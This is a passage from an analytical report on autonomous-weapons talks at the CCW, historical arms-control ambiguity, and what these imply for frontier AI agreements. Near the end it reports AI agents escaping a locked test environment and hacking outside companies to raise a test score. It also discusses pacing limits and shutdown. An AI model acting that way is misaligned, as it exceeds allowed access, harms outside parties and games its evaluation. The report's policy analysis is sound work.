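| Who | Task for the GGE | Timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | Negotiate a protocol | 25 days of talks and a draft in 2027 |
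| Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the responsible committee | Negotiate a protocol | 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft by 2028 |
| United States | Work on voluntary norms or guidelines | None stated |
| Russia | Remain "a forum for discussions" | None stated |

Schialer's plan offered five more days than the seven states' plan but gave opponents an extra year. Stop Killer Robots wanted a one-year limit, and a dozen states supported one at the conference.

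On 22 October France and Germany joined a coalition of 50 states, led by Ireland, that called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting. Britain did not join. If France and Germany still preferred a non-binding agreement in November, as the Guardian reported, they may have offered it as a fallback when it became clear that Russia would not move, or they may have signed the October call knowing that others would defeat it. Both explanations are equally plausible because the talks run by consensus, so nobody had to vote.

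China faced even less risk. The Guardian counted it among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one. Since Russia and the United States were sure to resist, China could take this position without deciding whether conditions were "ripe".

### Russia's fight over procedure

Russia delayed discussion of substance by disputing who could speak. On 12 and 13 November, two annual CCW meetings on mines and explosive remnants ended without adopting their agendas. Løvold reports that Russia would agree to the agendas only if observers spoke in a single slot at the end of the day, "in a non-politicised manner", and the whole slot stopped if any party complained about a speech.

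Russia's target was the European Union, an observer since 1995, which has often used its time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Ireland called the condition "a prospective veto" over what observers say. The United States and Britain also objected, so Moscow and Washington were not working together on everything. Russia blocked the agenda of the review conference itself on 16 November, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

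The conference never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. In *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, Deen (2026) quotes Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, who says that delegates worked informally all week. Informal talks leave a thinner public record, which helps governments that don't want their positions known.

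### The last two days

Løvold, who favours a treaty, tracked how the wording changed, relying on people in the room. Square brackets in a draft mark words that states have not agreed on.

| Time | Wording on the table |
|---|---|
| Thursday evening, 19 November | All the operative parts in square brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" to "protocol" |
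| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would "specify" and "codify" existing law |
| Friday night | A "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol", then the same without the presumption |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| 3:30 | "Negotiate" replaced by "elaborate", with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |
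| Just before 5:00 | The conference adopts the weaker mandate |

Each change after Friday afternoon's "framework protocol" was meant to win over Russia and the United States, and almost every one weakened the text. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions allowing "negotiations". Delegates suspected a tactic, since a negotiator without permission to negotiate cannot make concessions. A delegation would say the same thing whether its capital had firmly refused or had not answered, and other delegates cannot ask Moscow which it is.

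Under the surviving mandate, the GGE is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. According to Jurist, the group will recommend the instrument's legal form at the end. The parties would also have to agree to that form by consensus, so a state that objects to binding rules loses nothing by staying vague about them until then.

### Constructive ambiguity or delay?

Rauf calls the status and content of the future instrument "deliberately ambiguous". The mandate counts as constructive ambiguity because all the parties knew what they disagreed about. The open wording may or may not let them make progress while they still disagree.

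Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, and his foreign ministry called the result a "significant step forward", and pointed out that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. A president who has just brought 128 states to an agreement has reason to praise it, but the GGE's mandates do show some movement:

| Decided in | Task |
|---|---|
| 2021 | "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
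| 2023 | formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" |
| 2026 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The first two come from the official texts reproduced in UN (2022) and UN (2025). Over five years, the task has grown from measures to parts of an instrument, and then to a whole instrument. Russia also got less than it had asked for, because the group must draft something and not only hold discussions.

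The verb "elaborate" does not necessarily make a mandate weak. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the result was a binding treaty. The CCW parties named only "an instrument" as their goal, so the noun weakens their mandate more than the verb does.

The ICRC and the campaigners saw the outcome as a failure. In August the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) had presented the conference as the moment to launch negotiations. The ICRC later said it regretted that states had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted and said it put off a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute predicted that discussions would drag on for years.

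The critics have the better argument so far. Constructive ambiguity is useful when it sets aside one dispute so that the rest of an agreement can take effect. Security Council Resolution 1441, for example, left the use of force open but sent weapons inspectors back to Iraq within weeks. The November mandate leaves the legal form open and puts no other rule into effect. The GGE also cannot easily write the content first and choose the form later, as the deletion of the "shall" paragraph in September showed.

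The Swiss view will look stronger if the GGE uses its 2027 sessions to restore some of what it cut in September or to write detailed prohibitions. If delegations again remove any wording that sounds like a treaty, the mandate will have amounted to a two-year delay.

### Why governments care which forum it is

Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that the CCW was the best possible platform and that discussing the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive. Two months later it blocked three CCW meetings within five days. The two positions are consistent if Russia values the forum for the ability to block. Türkiye also wants the subject to stay in the CCW, "on the basis of consensus".

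A better reason to prefer the CCW is that the states with the most advanced autonomous weapons belong to it. A treaty without them would mostly bind governments that have few such weapons. Britain's delegate gave a related reason in September, saying that the CCW grounds the discussion in humanitarian law. This argument is sound, though it has also helped Britain avoid saying whether it would accept a treaty.

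The argument would be stronger if the CCW still produced rules, but its last protocol dates from 2003. That protocol mainly deals with clearing up explosives after the fighting, so the Guardian's claim that the CCW has passed no new law regulating weapons in 30 years is defensible.

At summits such as REAIM, no government can veto the text, and one that dislikes it can only leave its name off a public list. The text can therefore stay as it is and lose supporters, whereas a consensus text is cut back until everyone can accept it. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, describes how the third REAIM text tried to turn the principles of the first two into practice. Far fewer governments signed it than had signed the second. Governments that prefer to stay unclear have reason to avoid a process that becomes more specific each time.

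Treaty supporters have a different worry about summits, that voluntary principles might replace law. Some want a separate treaty process instead, like the one that produced the 1997 landmine treaty. In November, Grete Herlofson, secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway to prepare one. Rauf thinks the chances of such a process depend on what the GGE achieves by 2028 and on whether the treaty's supporters are willing to change forum.

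### The Article 8 route

The CCW itself contains a way round its consensus practice. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) explains how Article 8 of the convention works:

1. One state or a group of states sends the UN Secretary-General a written proposal for a new protocol.
2. The Secretary-General writes to all 128 parties to ask for their views.
3. If a majority agrees, which means at least 65, the Secretary-General convenes a negotiating conference.
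4. Every state may attend, whether or not it belongs to the CCW.

No state can veto the request. After the September session, Human Rights Watch counted 70 parties in favour of moving to negotiations, five more than necessary. But the proposal would fail if six of them changed their minds, and supporting talks that include the United States and Russia is easier than calling a conference that both might boycott.

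Silence would also count against the proposal. If CCW parties replied at the same rate as UN members did when the Secretary-General collected their views in 2024 (about 73 of 193), he would hear from about 48, too few even if all of them said yes. More would probably reply, because the stakes would be higher and campaigners would press governments to answer. But a government that did not want a conference could ignore the request, and nobody could tell whether it was opposed or its only disarmament diplomat had been too busy to reply.

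Even a successful request for a conference might not end the veto. Article 8 provides that new protocols "shall be adopted in the same manner as this Convention", and states adopted the convention by consensus in 1980. An opponent could attend and argue that a new protocol also needs consensus. So could North Korea, which is outside the CCW and has no vote on whether to hold the conference. Supporters could answer that a conference sets its own rules of procedure, and this would probably be the first dispute.

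## What did unclear positions lead to in earlier arms control?

The CCW parties have until 2028 to settle the legal form of the instrument they agreed in November to draft. Earlier negotiators also left awkward points open. Some settled them within days, but others were still arguing about them seven years later.

### Blinding lasers, 1995

China has repeatedly named the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers as a model for rules on autonomous weapons. The protocol is narrow because armies already used lasers to measure distances and mark targets. Doswald-Beck, who took part in the talks as an ICRC lawyer, recounts in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that Britain and France feared a general ban on blinding people with lasers would lead to war crimes charges against soldiers who blinded someone by accident.

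The delegates instead banned a type of weapon, which an American proposal described as lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. The Americans said the phrase covered any weapon that had blinding as one of its functions. The French took it to mean a weapon with no other function, and Britain preferred the word "primarily". Several new lasers could damage both eyes and optical sights, so under the French reading a manufacturer could have escaped the ban by naming a second use. The ICRC urged the delegates to write the American meaning into the text, and they did in just over a week.

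| Weapon or conduct | Under the protocol |
|---|---|
| Using a laser designed to blind permanently, even if it has other functions | Banned |
| Giving or selling such a laser to anyone | Banned |
| Developing, making or storing it | Not banned |
| Dazzling someone temporarily | Not banned |
| Blinding someone by accident with a rangefinder | Not banned, but states must take feasible precautions |
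| Using a laser to damage a camera or sensor | Not banned |
| Aiming a laser at a soldier who is looking through binoculars | Unclear |

A laser aimed at a soldier's binoculars would leave them unharmed and blind the soldier. Doswald-Beck argues that nobody could call this an accidental effect, but the protocol on blinding lasers exempts lasers "used against optical equipment" without distinguishing such cases. Ten states also wanted to ban production. Four objected that a production ban would require verification and that there was no time to negotiate it.

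China's 2022 proposal on autonomous weapons is much narrower than the laser protocol it was modeled on. It covers only weapons that have all five of its listed traits, whereas one forbidden function is enough to make a weapon illegal under the protocol.

China's position on lasers was also unclear until the talks began. Before the 1995 conference it had said only that delegates should concentrate on landmines. That spring a Chinese company, Norinco, had offered a portable laser at an arms fair and promised in a leaflet that it would "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. The United States had openly opposed a protocol in January, when its delegate said the difficulties would "outweigh any arguable humanitarian benefits", according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. The Pentagon reversed this policy on 1 September, after a critical report by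 Human Rights Watch and a letter from 51 members of Congress. At the first negotiating session, on 26 September, China said it was ready to discuss wording. It also criticised a German draft as too lax because it would not have covered a soldier who blinded people on his own initiative.

Both countries then gave up more than the protocol required. The Pentagon cancelled a rifle-mounted laser that could blind at up to a kilometre, although its makers described it as a weapon against optical equipment. Norinco apparently withdrew its product. Doswald-Beck wrote only months later and could not know whether this restraint would last. The gaps in the protocol did little early harm because neither army had come to depend on the weapon.

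### A "heavy" missile, 1972

The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I, their first agreement to limit long-range nuclear missiles, in May 1972. They promised not to convert launchers for "light" land-based missiles into launchers for "heavy" ones. Washington cared because a large missile could carry several warheads. Enough of them might have destroyed America's land-based missiles in a surprise attack, according to an official U.S. Department of Defense history.

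The American and Soviet governments never agreed on what counted as a "heavy" missile. On the last day of the talks, the American delegation said it would count any missile with a volume "significantly greater" than that of the largest light missile in service, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *SALT I*. The Soviet delegation replied that a definition was not essential and that it did not accept the American one, according to a 1979 State Department report printed in the record of a U.S. Senate hearing. Moscow therefore deliberately left its own limit unclear, and Washington knew this when it signed.

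The two sides did agree that the dimensions of missile silos could grow by no more than 10–15 per cent, but they did not say whether width and depth could both grow by that much. If a silo grew by 15 per cent in every dimension, its volume would grow by 52 per cent.

The Soviet Union then began replacing its light SS-11 missiles with larger ones, including the SS-19. In *Safeguard in SALT*, the conservative activist Schlafly wrote that the new missiles could deliver three to five times as much weight as the SS-11 and called them an open violation. She also quoted Henry Kissinger, then the president's national security adviser, as saying at a White House briefing in June 1972 that the agreement contained a "safeguard" against such replacements. Schlafly was campaigning against the agreement, so her figures need caution. The State Department concluded that the SS-19 was not a violation.

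Washington raised the Soviet SS-19 missile with Moscow in early 1975. That July, Kissinger (1975), in *National Security Council Meeting on SALT Issues*, reported a "breakthrough" because the Soviets had agreed to define a heavy missile by its total weight. The Pentagon preferred to measure throw-weight, the load a missile can deliver. The 1979 SALT II treaty, reproduced in The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, defines a missile as heavy if it exceeds the heaviest light missile already deployed on either measure. The heaviest light missile at the time was the SS-19, so the definition that ended the dispute also classed the SS-19 as light.

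The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* argues that the gaps in SALT I came from Soviet strategic interests rather than accident. The timing supports this, since a missile takes years to develop and Soviet engineers must have been working on the SS-19 while Soviet diplomats were calling a definition unnecessary. But the United States also gained from signing, because the agreement stopped both sides from starting new land-based launchers. *SALT Treaties*, an encyclopedia entry, credits the two SALT agreements with bridging the years until the reductions of the early 1990s.

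SALT I also gave the two governments a private commission where they could question each other about ambiguous activities. The Soviets complained there about shelters that the Americans had put over missile silos during construction. The United States said the shelters protected against the weather, but it made them almost 50 per cent smaller in 1977 and stopped using them in 1979. The Americans also asked about an air defence radar that seemed to be tracking ballistic missiles, and the activity soon stopped. The laser protocol has no such body. Austria proposed a clause on consultation, which India strongly supported, but the delegates ran out of time.

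### Landmines and cluster munitions

States that wanted to ban landmines and cluster munitions could not get consensus in the CCW, so they negotiated elsewhere. The CCW parties tightened their rules on mines in May 1996 without banning them. Canada then invited governments that wanted a total ban to negotiate one, and they finished the treaty in 1997. The United States wanted an exception for Korea and withdrew its proposals when the others rejected it. Blanchard and Goussac cite this withdrawal as important to the treaty's adoption. The others could finish a strong text because the United States had made its position clear and stopped bargaining.

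By 2008 the Mine Ban Treaty had 156 parties, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster excuses* (2008). The Arms Control Association's *107 Countries Approve Cluster Munitions Treaty* reported that production of and trade in anti-personnel mines had essentially stopped, and that most of the major producers outside the treaty had generally stopped laying new ones. The recent withdrawals by states bordering Russia suggest that the norm against these mines is weaker where governments expect a war.

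A cluster munition scatters small bomblets over a wide area, and those that fail to explode can kill civilians years later. Israel fired cluster munitions into Lebanon in 2006 and left perhaps a million unexploded bomblets there. Russia, the United States and some other CCW parties still refused to speed up work on these weapons, and that November Norway announced separate talks. The Acronym Institute reports that in February 2007, 46 states, including Britain, France and Germany, promised to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008 on cluster munitions that "cause unacceptable harm".

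The phrase "unacceptable harm" was constructive ambiguity, since no government had to say which of its own weapons caused it. The following month Britain gave up its "dumb" cluster munitions but kept the M85, which it called "smart" because its bomblets could self-destruct. The Cluster Munition Coalition's *UK Moves Closer to Cluster Bomb Ban* (2007) objected that the same bomblets had failed in huge numbers in Lebanon. Several American allies, including France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, also worried that the ban would cover weapons they owned, according to the journal Disarmament Diplomacy.

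Britain's position was still unclear during the final conference, in Dublin in May 2008. Gordon Brown, the prime minister, had asked the defence ministry to review it. A week before the conference ended, Human Rights Watch complained that the British delegates had not changed their position and wondered whether Brown's request was an election gimmick. On 28 May Brown announced that Britain would support a ban on all cluster bombs, including those in service. He overruled the defence chiefs, according to the newspaper report *UK to scrap cluster bombs as call for world ban renewed* (Brown, 2008).

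By then the negotiators had replaced "unacceptable harm" with a test. A munition escapes the ban only if it contains fewer than ten bomblets, and if every bomblet:

- weighs between 4 and 20 kilograms;
- is designed to detect and attack a single target;
- can destroy itself electronically;
- can deactivate itself electronically.

A munition that fails any one of these conditions is illegal. Under China's five-trait list, by contrast, a weapon that lacks any one trait is exempt from the ban. A government that wants a narrow ban with few loopholes could therefore attach the strict conditions to the exemption.

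Britain and other American allies also obtained a clause that lets members take part in joint operations with countries that still use cluster munitions. A similar clause in a treaty on autonomous weapons could meet one of the practical objections of Britain and Australia, which develop such systems with the United States.

Two days after Brown's announcement, 107 countries agreed to the text. The Cluster Munition Coalition (2010) called Britain's change of position a major factor in many other states' decisions, and Blanchard and Goussac write that it helped attract other states with stockpiles. Campaigners had widely accused Britain of leading the effort to weaken the treaty, so its change removed a large obstacle. It is harder to say how many governments would have refused without it, since most had come to Dublin to finish a treaty. Borrie (2009) notes in *Unacceptable Harm* that France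 withdrew its own cluster shell in connection with signing, but this does not show that Britain persuaded it. Britain had destroyed 38.7 million bomblets by December 2013, according to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United Kingdom*.

Britain's example did not persuade the largest stockpilers. China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States stayed out of the Norwegian talks and said they preferred the CCW. A Danish ambassador estimated in 2008 that countries outside the talks held more than 90 per cent of the world's cluster munitions. The CCW never adopted a protocol on these weapons.

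### Does a ban need a disaster first?

Some diplomats told Blanchard and Goussac that Lebanon showed arms control sometimes needs a humanitarian disaster to progress, and some expected the GGE to need one too.

The laser protocol is a counterexample, because states adopted it before any army had used the weapon to blind soldiers in battle. But it still needed a shock. Doswald-Beck says many governments were indifferent until the Chinese and American lasers arrived, because they had thought such weapons were far in the future. Autonomous weapons have already passed that stage. Armies are buying them and companies are advertising them, yet the GGE agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument.

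A disaster might also do less to bring about a treaty on autonomous weapons than the use of cluster munitions in Lebanon did to bring about a ban on those weapons. In Lebanon, deminers could collect and count the unexploded bomblets. After a drone attack like the one reported in Libya, a government could deny that the weapon had acted autonomously, and the public's anger might fade before the facts were settled.

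### Israel's undeclared nuclear weapons

Israel has never confirmed or denied having nuclear weapons, although outside researchers commonly estimate that it has about 90 warheads. Since the 1960s its governments have repeated that Israel will not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East. In 1968 American officials asked what "introduce" meant. Yitzhak Rabin, then Israel's ambassador in Washington, suggested that a weapon did not count as introduced if nobody had tested or announced it.

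In 1969, Richard Nixon and Golda Meir reached a private understanding that Israel would not test or declare a nuclear weapon and the United States would stop pressing it to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1986, Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician, gave photographs of the Dimona nuclear site to a British newspaper. Israel imprisoned him and still did not declare a weapon.

Israel's policy meets every part of the test for strategic ambiguity, since Israel could be clear, repeats the same words and names no condition for changing them. But it works differently from the "deterrence by doubt" in Baliga and Sjöström's model, where an enemy does not know whether a country is armed. Few governments doubt that Israel is. Israel withholds an official admission, which would force others to respond. Arab governments would face more pressure at home to build weapons of their own, and Washington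 would have to defend an openly nuclear ally while opposing other countries' programmes.

Israel's nuclear ambiguity also has drawbacks. Israeli voters and members of parliament cannot openly debate how many weapons the country should have or when it might use them. Israel cannot negotiate limits on an arsenal it does not acknowledge. Egypt and other states have pressed for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons for decades, and disagreement over a conference on the subject kept the 2015 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty from reaching agreement. The weapons also did not stop Egypt and Syria from attacking in 1973, although they may have limited the two countries' aims.

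Israel's nuclear ambiguity has lasted for more than half a century, but force has helped keep it stable. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and it attacked Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Without those attacks, another government in the region might have acquired the bomb, and Israel might then have wanted to declare its own.

### When ambiguity buys time

| Case | What was left unclear | Who could gain from the gap | How long it lasted |
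|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | "Specifically designed" | Makers of lasers with two uses | About a week |
| Cluster munitions | "Unacceptable harm" | Owners of newer types, such as Britain | 15 months |
| SALT I | "Heavy" | The Soviet Union | 7 years |
| Israel's arsenal | Whether it exists | Israel and, in part, the United States | More than 50 years |

Vague wording helped most when the government that gained from it would soon have to choose. Britain could keep the M85 while diplomats discussed "unacceptable harm", but the other states were going to finish a treaty in Dublin with or without Britain. The Soviet Union faced no such pressure, because no agreement was possible without it and each year without a definition let it deploy more SS-19s.

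SALT I was to last five years, and the United States and the Soviet Union hoped to replace it within that time, but they signed SALT II almost two years after the deadline.

How much a state needed the weapon also mattered. The American army could give up a laser it had not yet bought in large numbers, and Britain could do without its cluster bombs, but large missiles were the core of the Soviet Union's nuclear forces.

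Misplaced public confidence made the SALT dispute worse. If Kissinger did promise a safeguard, he told Americans that the agreement had settled a point he knew was unresolved. When the SS-19 appeared, critics could say that Moscow had cheated and Washington had been fooled, although Moscow had broken no rule. Israel's ambiguity has avoided this kind of dispute with Washington because both governments understood the arrangement and neither wanted to end it.

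The GGE's new mandate resembles SALT I more than the cluster munition talks. Major powers are developing autonomous weapons while the group drafts, and they consider many of these weapons important. Because the group works by consensus, supporters of new rules cannot finish without those powers. That would change if supporters got round the consensus rule through Article 8 of the CCW or began talks elsewhere. Britain, France and Germany would then have to decide whether to join, as they did with cluster munitions in 2008.

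### How much can four cases prove?

These cases are famous, and they may be unrepresentative because historians write more about talks that ended in a treaty or a scandal than about vague positions that led to nothing. Each case also has other possible explanations. Governments may have banned blinding lasers because the weapon was useless to them, regardless of the wording, and the SS-19 might have caused a quarrel even if both sides had agreed on a definition. Any conditions drawn from these cases after the fact will fit them, so that fit is little evidence that the conditions apply elsewhere.

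The Security Council's open wording on Israel's withdrawal in 1967 and on Iraq in 2002 offers a small check on these conditions, because neither case was used to form them. Israel held the land, could build on it and never faced a moment when it had to choose, and the dispute continues. On Iraq, the United States and Britain acted on their own reading. Both cases fit the idea that open wording leads to a later dispute when one side can act on its own reading while the others wait. They are still weak evidence, partly because there are only two and partly because scholars chose these well-known cases for the trouble their wording caused.

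The GGE's next two years will be a better test of this argument, because nobody knows the result yet. If these conditions matter, the group will probably find it easiest to define and ban weapons that no major power plans to use. It will probably also leave the legal form of any agreement open until the end of 2028, unless supporters of a treaty start negotiating in a forum where Russia and the United States cannot block them. An early agreement on a binding protocol that includes both countries would count against the whole argument.

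## What does this imply for agreements on frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. No group of governments has produced a draft text on frontier AI comparable to the GGE's. Companies that build the models have written most of the proposals. The United States and China have agreed mainly to talk and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Any serious agreement would need both governments, and neither has accepted binding rules on autonomous weapons.

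### What is on the table

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The signatories, who included senior executives, wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Fortune, 2026).

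*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a statement in which OpenAI backed the letter. The company expected that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, but it did not say how much acceleration would be too much. China likewise supports a weapons treaty "when conditions are ripe" without saying what those conditions are.

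In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit, and pacing of the frontier. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its staff. The speed limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Under it, a lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026).

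Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. He wants Washington to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported. A lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Their suggested yardstick was perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

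(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that gives every correct word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a cap on capability sets a minimum perplexity.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier". He published the company's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push labs towards reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A lab close to the limit could train its model to complete tasks instead of improving its text prediction, which would make the model more useful and perhaps more dangerous without bringing it closer to the limit.

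The strictest proposals come from people outside AI companies. Scher, Abecassis and two co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, propose halting dangerous advances until AI development can proceed safely, while keeping today's safe applications (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*).

| Proposal | Whom it would restrain | What would trigger a limit |
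|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Nobody yet | Not stated |
| Amodei's outline | Frontier labs, under American law | A much stronger model |
| OpenAI's proposal | Labs that agree to it | A set level of capability |
| Scher and colleagues | Developers in the states that join | Already met, since the halt comes first |

By the test used for governments, OpenAI became clearer between July and November. In July it accepted the idea of a slowdown without naming a condition, and in November it named something that others could measure and criticise. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop building AI if it came to believe that safe development was impossible, but he does not say in that passage what would convince him.

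### What governments have said

At home, Donald Trump prefers voluntary measures. On 29 September he and six AI firms signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) summed up the terms for Axios as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". In November Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" and that his government would oppose "any form of robust regulation" (IANS, 2026, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*).

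Trump has been less definite about what he might agree with China. In May he said that he and Xi Jinping had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails", as quoted in Salvador's *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support* (2026), an article for a pro-Trump group. In September the two governments agreed to hold an AI Dialogue, with an exchange due in November, and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists both agreements. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

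The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). On 20 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced an agreement on military uses. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he described it in two ways. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement.

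Bessent's two versions differ greatly. Suppose a general orders an attack on an airfield, and 200 drones then choose their own targets there. The first version forbids this unless a human also takes part in each drone's decision. The second allows it because a human launched the operation, and would let both armies keep every autonomous weapon they are developing. On the day Bessent spoke, American and Russian diplomats in Geneva were still resisting a mandate to negotiate rules on such weapons.

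The AI summits, which began in Britain in 2023, have drawn support for even broader principles. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 signatories, including China, France and India, endorsed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Britain said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. A year later, the United States and China both endorsed the declaration from the New Delhi summit.

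The US signed in New Delhi after refusing in Paris, but this is weak evidence about whether it would accept limits on frontier AI. In New Delhi the head of the US delegation recalled that Vice President JD Vance had used the Paris summit to turn the conversation "from safety to opportunity" (Kratsios 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). The Indian text was voluntary and mainly about spreading AI's benefits, so Washington could sign it without changing its policy. Britain's refusal in Paris is harder to interpret, because its explanation could have come from either a government that wanted stronger language on security or one that wanted to stay close to Washington.

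### Which reasons for vagueness carry over

The US government expects to win the AI race, which gives it a reason to wait before signing an agreement. Bessent said that Chinese firms building their own AI chips were "probably many years behind", and that American labs needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. By the earlier example of an arms race with autonomous weapons, waiting looks better than signing if Washington puts its chance of staying ahead above 70 per cent.

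Distrust also carries over to agreements on frontier AI. New American curbs on AI chips have strained the détente between the United States and China, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). Beijing could reasonably suspect that a limit on large models was meant to preserve the American lead, and Washington could suspect that Chinese labs would keep training them in secret.

Trump openly opposes regulation, so refusing an agreement probably does him little harm. China again has more to lose from refusing, since its leaders have presented it as the country that wants cooperation on safety. As long as Washington rejects limits, Xi can recommend human control without saying what China would give up for it. Russia and the United States allowed China to do the same in Geneva. If Washington named terms it could accept, China's answer would be more informative than anything its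 leaders have said.

Companies also have reputations to protect. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits chose it for its responsible practices, and that rivals copied those practices after candidates told them this. A lab that publicly dismissed all limits might lose staff, but it could avoid that by supporting limits in principle and leaving the conditions open. A company's general support for "pacing" is therefore weak evidence that it would accept specific limits, just as a state's yes vote in the General Assembly is.

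The consensus rule matters less in talks between two governments. In the CCW, a state can stay silent while another objects, whereas in two-party talks each government can ask the other directly and notice if it doesn't answer. But these talks leave little public record, so the public and other governments may learn less from them than from a UN vote.

### How to write a limit that nothing meets

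China's proposed ban on autonomous weapons applies only to a weapon with all five listed traits, so almost no real weapon falls under it. Negotiators could make the same mistake with AI models, or do it on purpose. Suppose a treaty banned any model that:

1. outperforms the best human experts in every field;
2. improves itself without any human involvement;
3. cannot be shut down by its developer;
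4. has already caused deaths on a large scale.

Each of the four traits describes a real danger, and a government could defend each in good faith. But the ban would apply only once a model had all four, which would be too late.

A real incident shows how little such a rule would cover. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two outside companies. They did this to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The agents were not better than humans at everything, OpenAI could still shut them down, and nobody died, so the invented treaty would have given their developer no new duties.

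A single adjective can create a loophole, just as a long list can. If a law banned only "full" recursive self-improvement, a lab could keep one engineer to approve each stage and argue that its process was not full. Amodei's waiting period avoids part of this problem because inspectors can count days. But they would still need to agree on which models are "much stronger" than the last, which requires a measure of capability such as the one OpenAI and Anthropic are arguing about.

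*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* offers another solution. It appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the danger of superhuman AI. The draft defines artificial superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether a model met that definition, so the draft presumes that any development beyond its limits, and without advance permission from the treaty's agency, is aimed at superintelligence. Inspectors therefore do not have to prove what the model could do. The ban on cluster munitions similarly attaches its strict conditions to the exemption.

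Another option is a rule that applies if a model shows any one of several warning signs, such as a high score on a hacking test or an unusually large training run. The rule would catch some harmless models, which is acceptable if it triggers an outside review but not if it triggers a ban.

### Counting data centres

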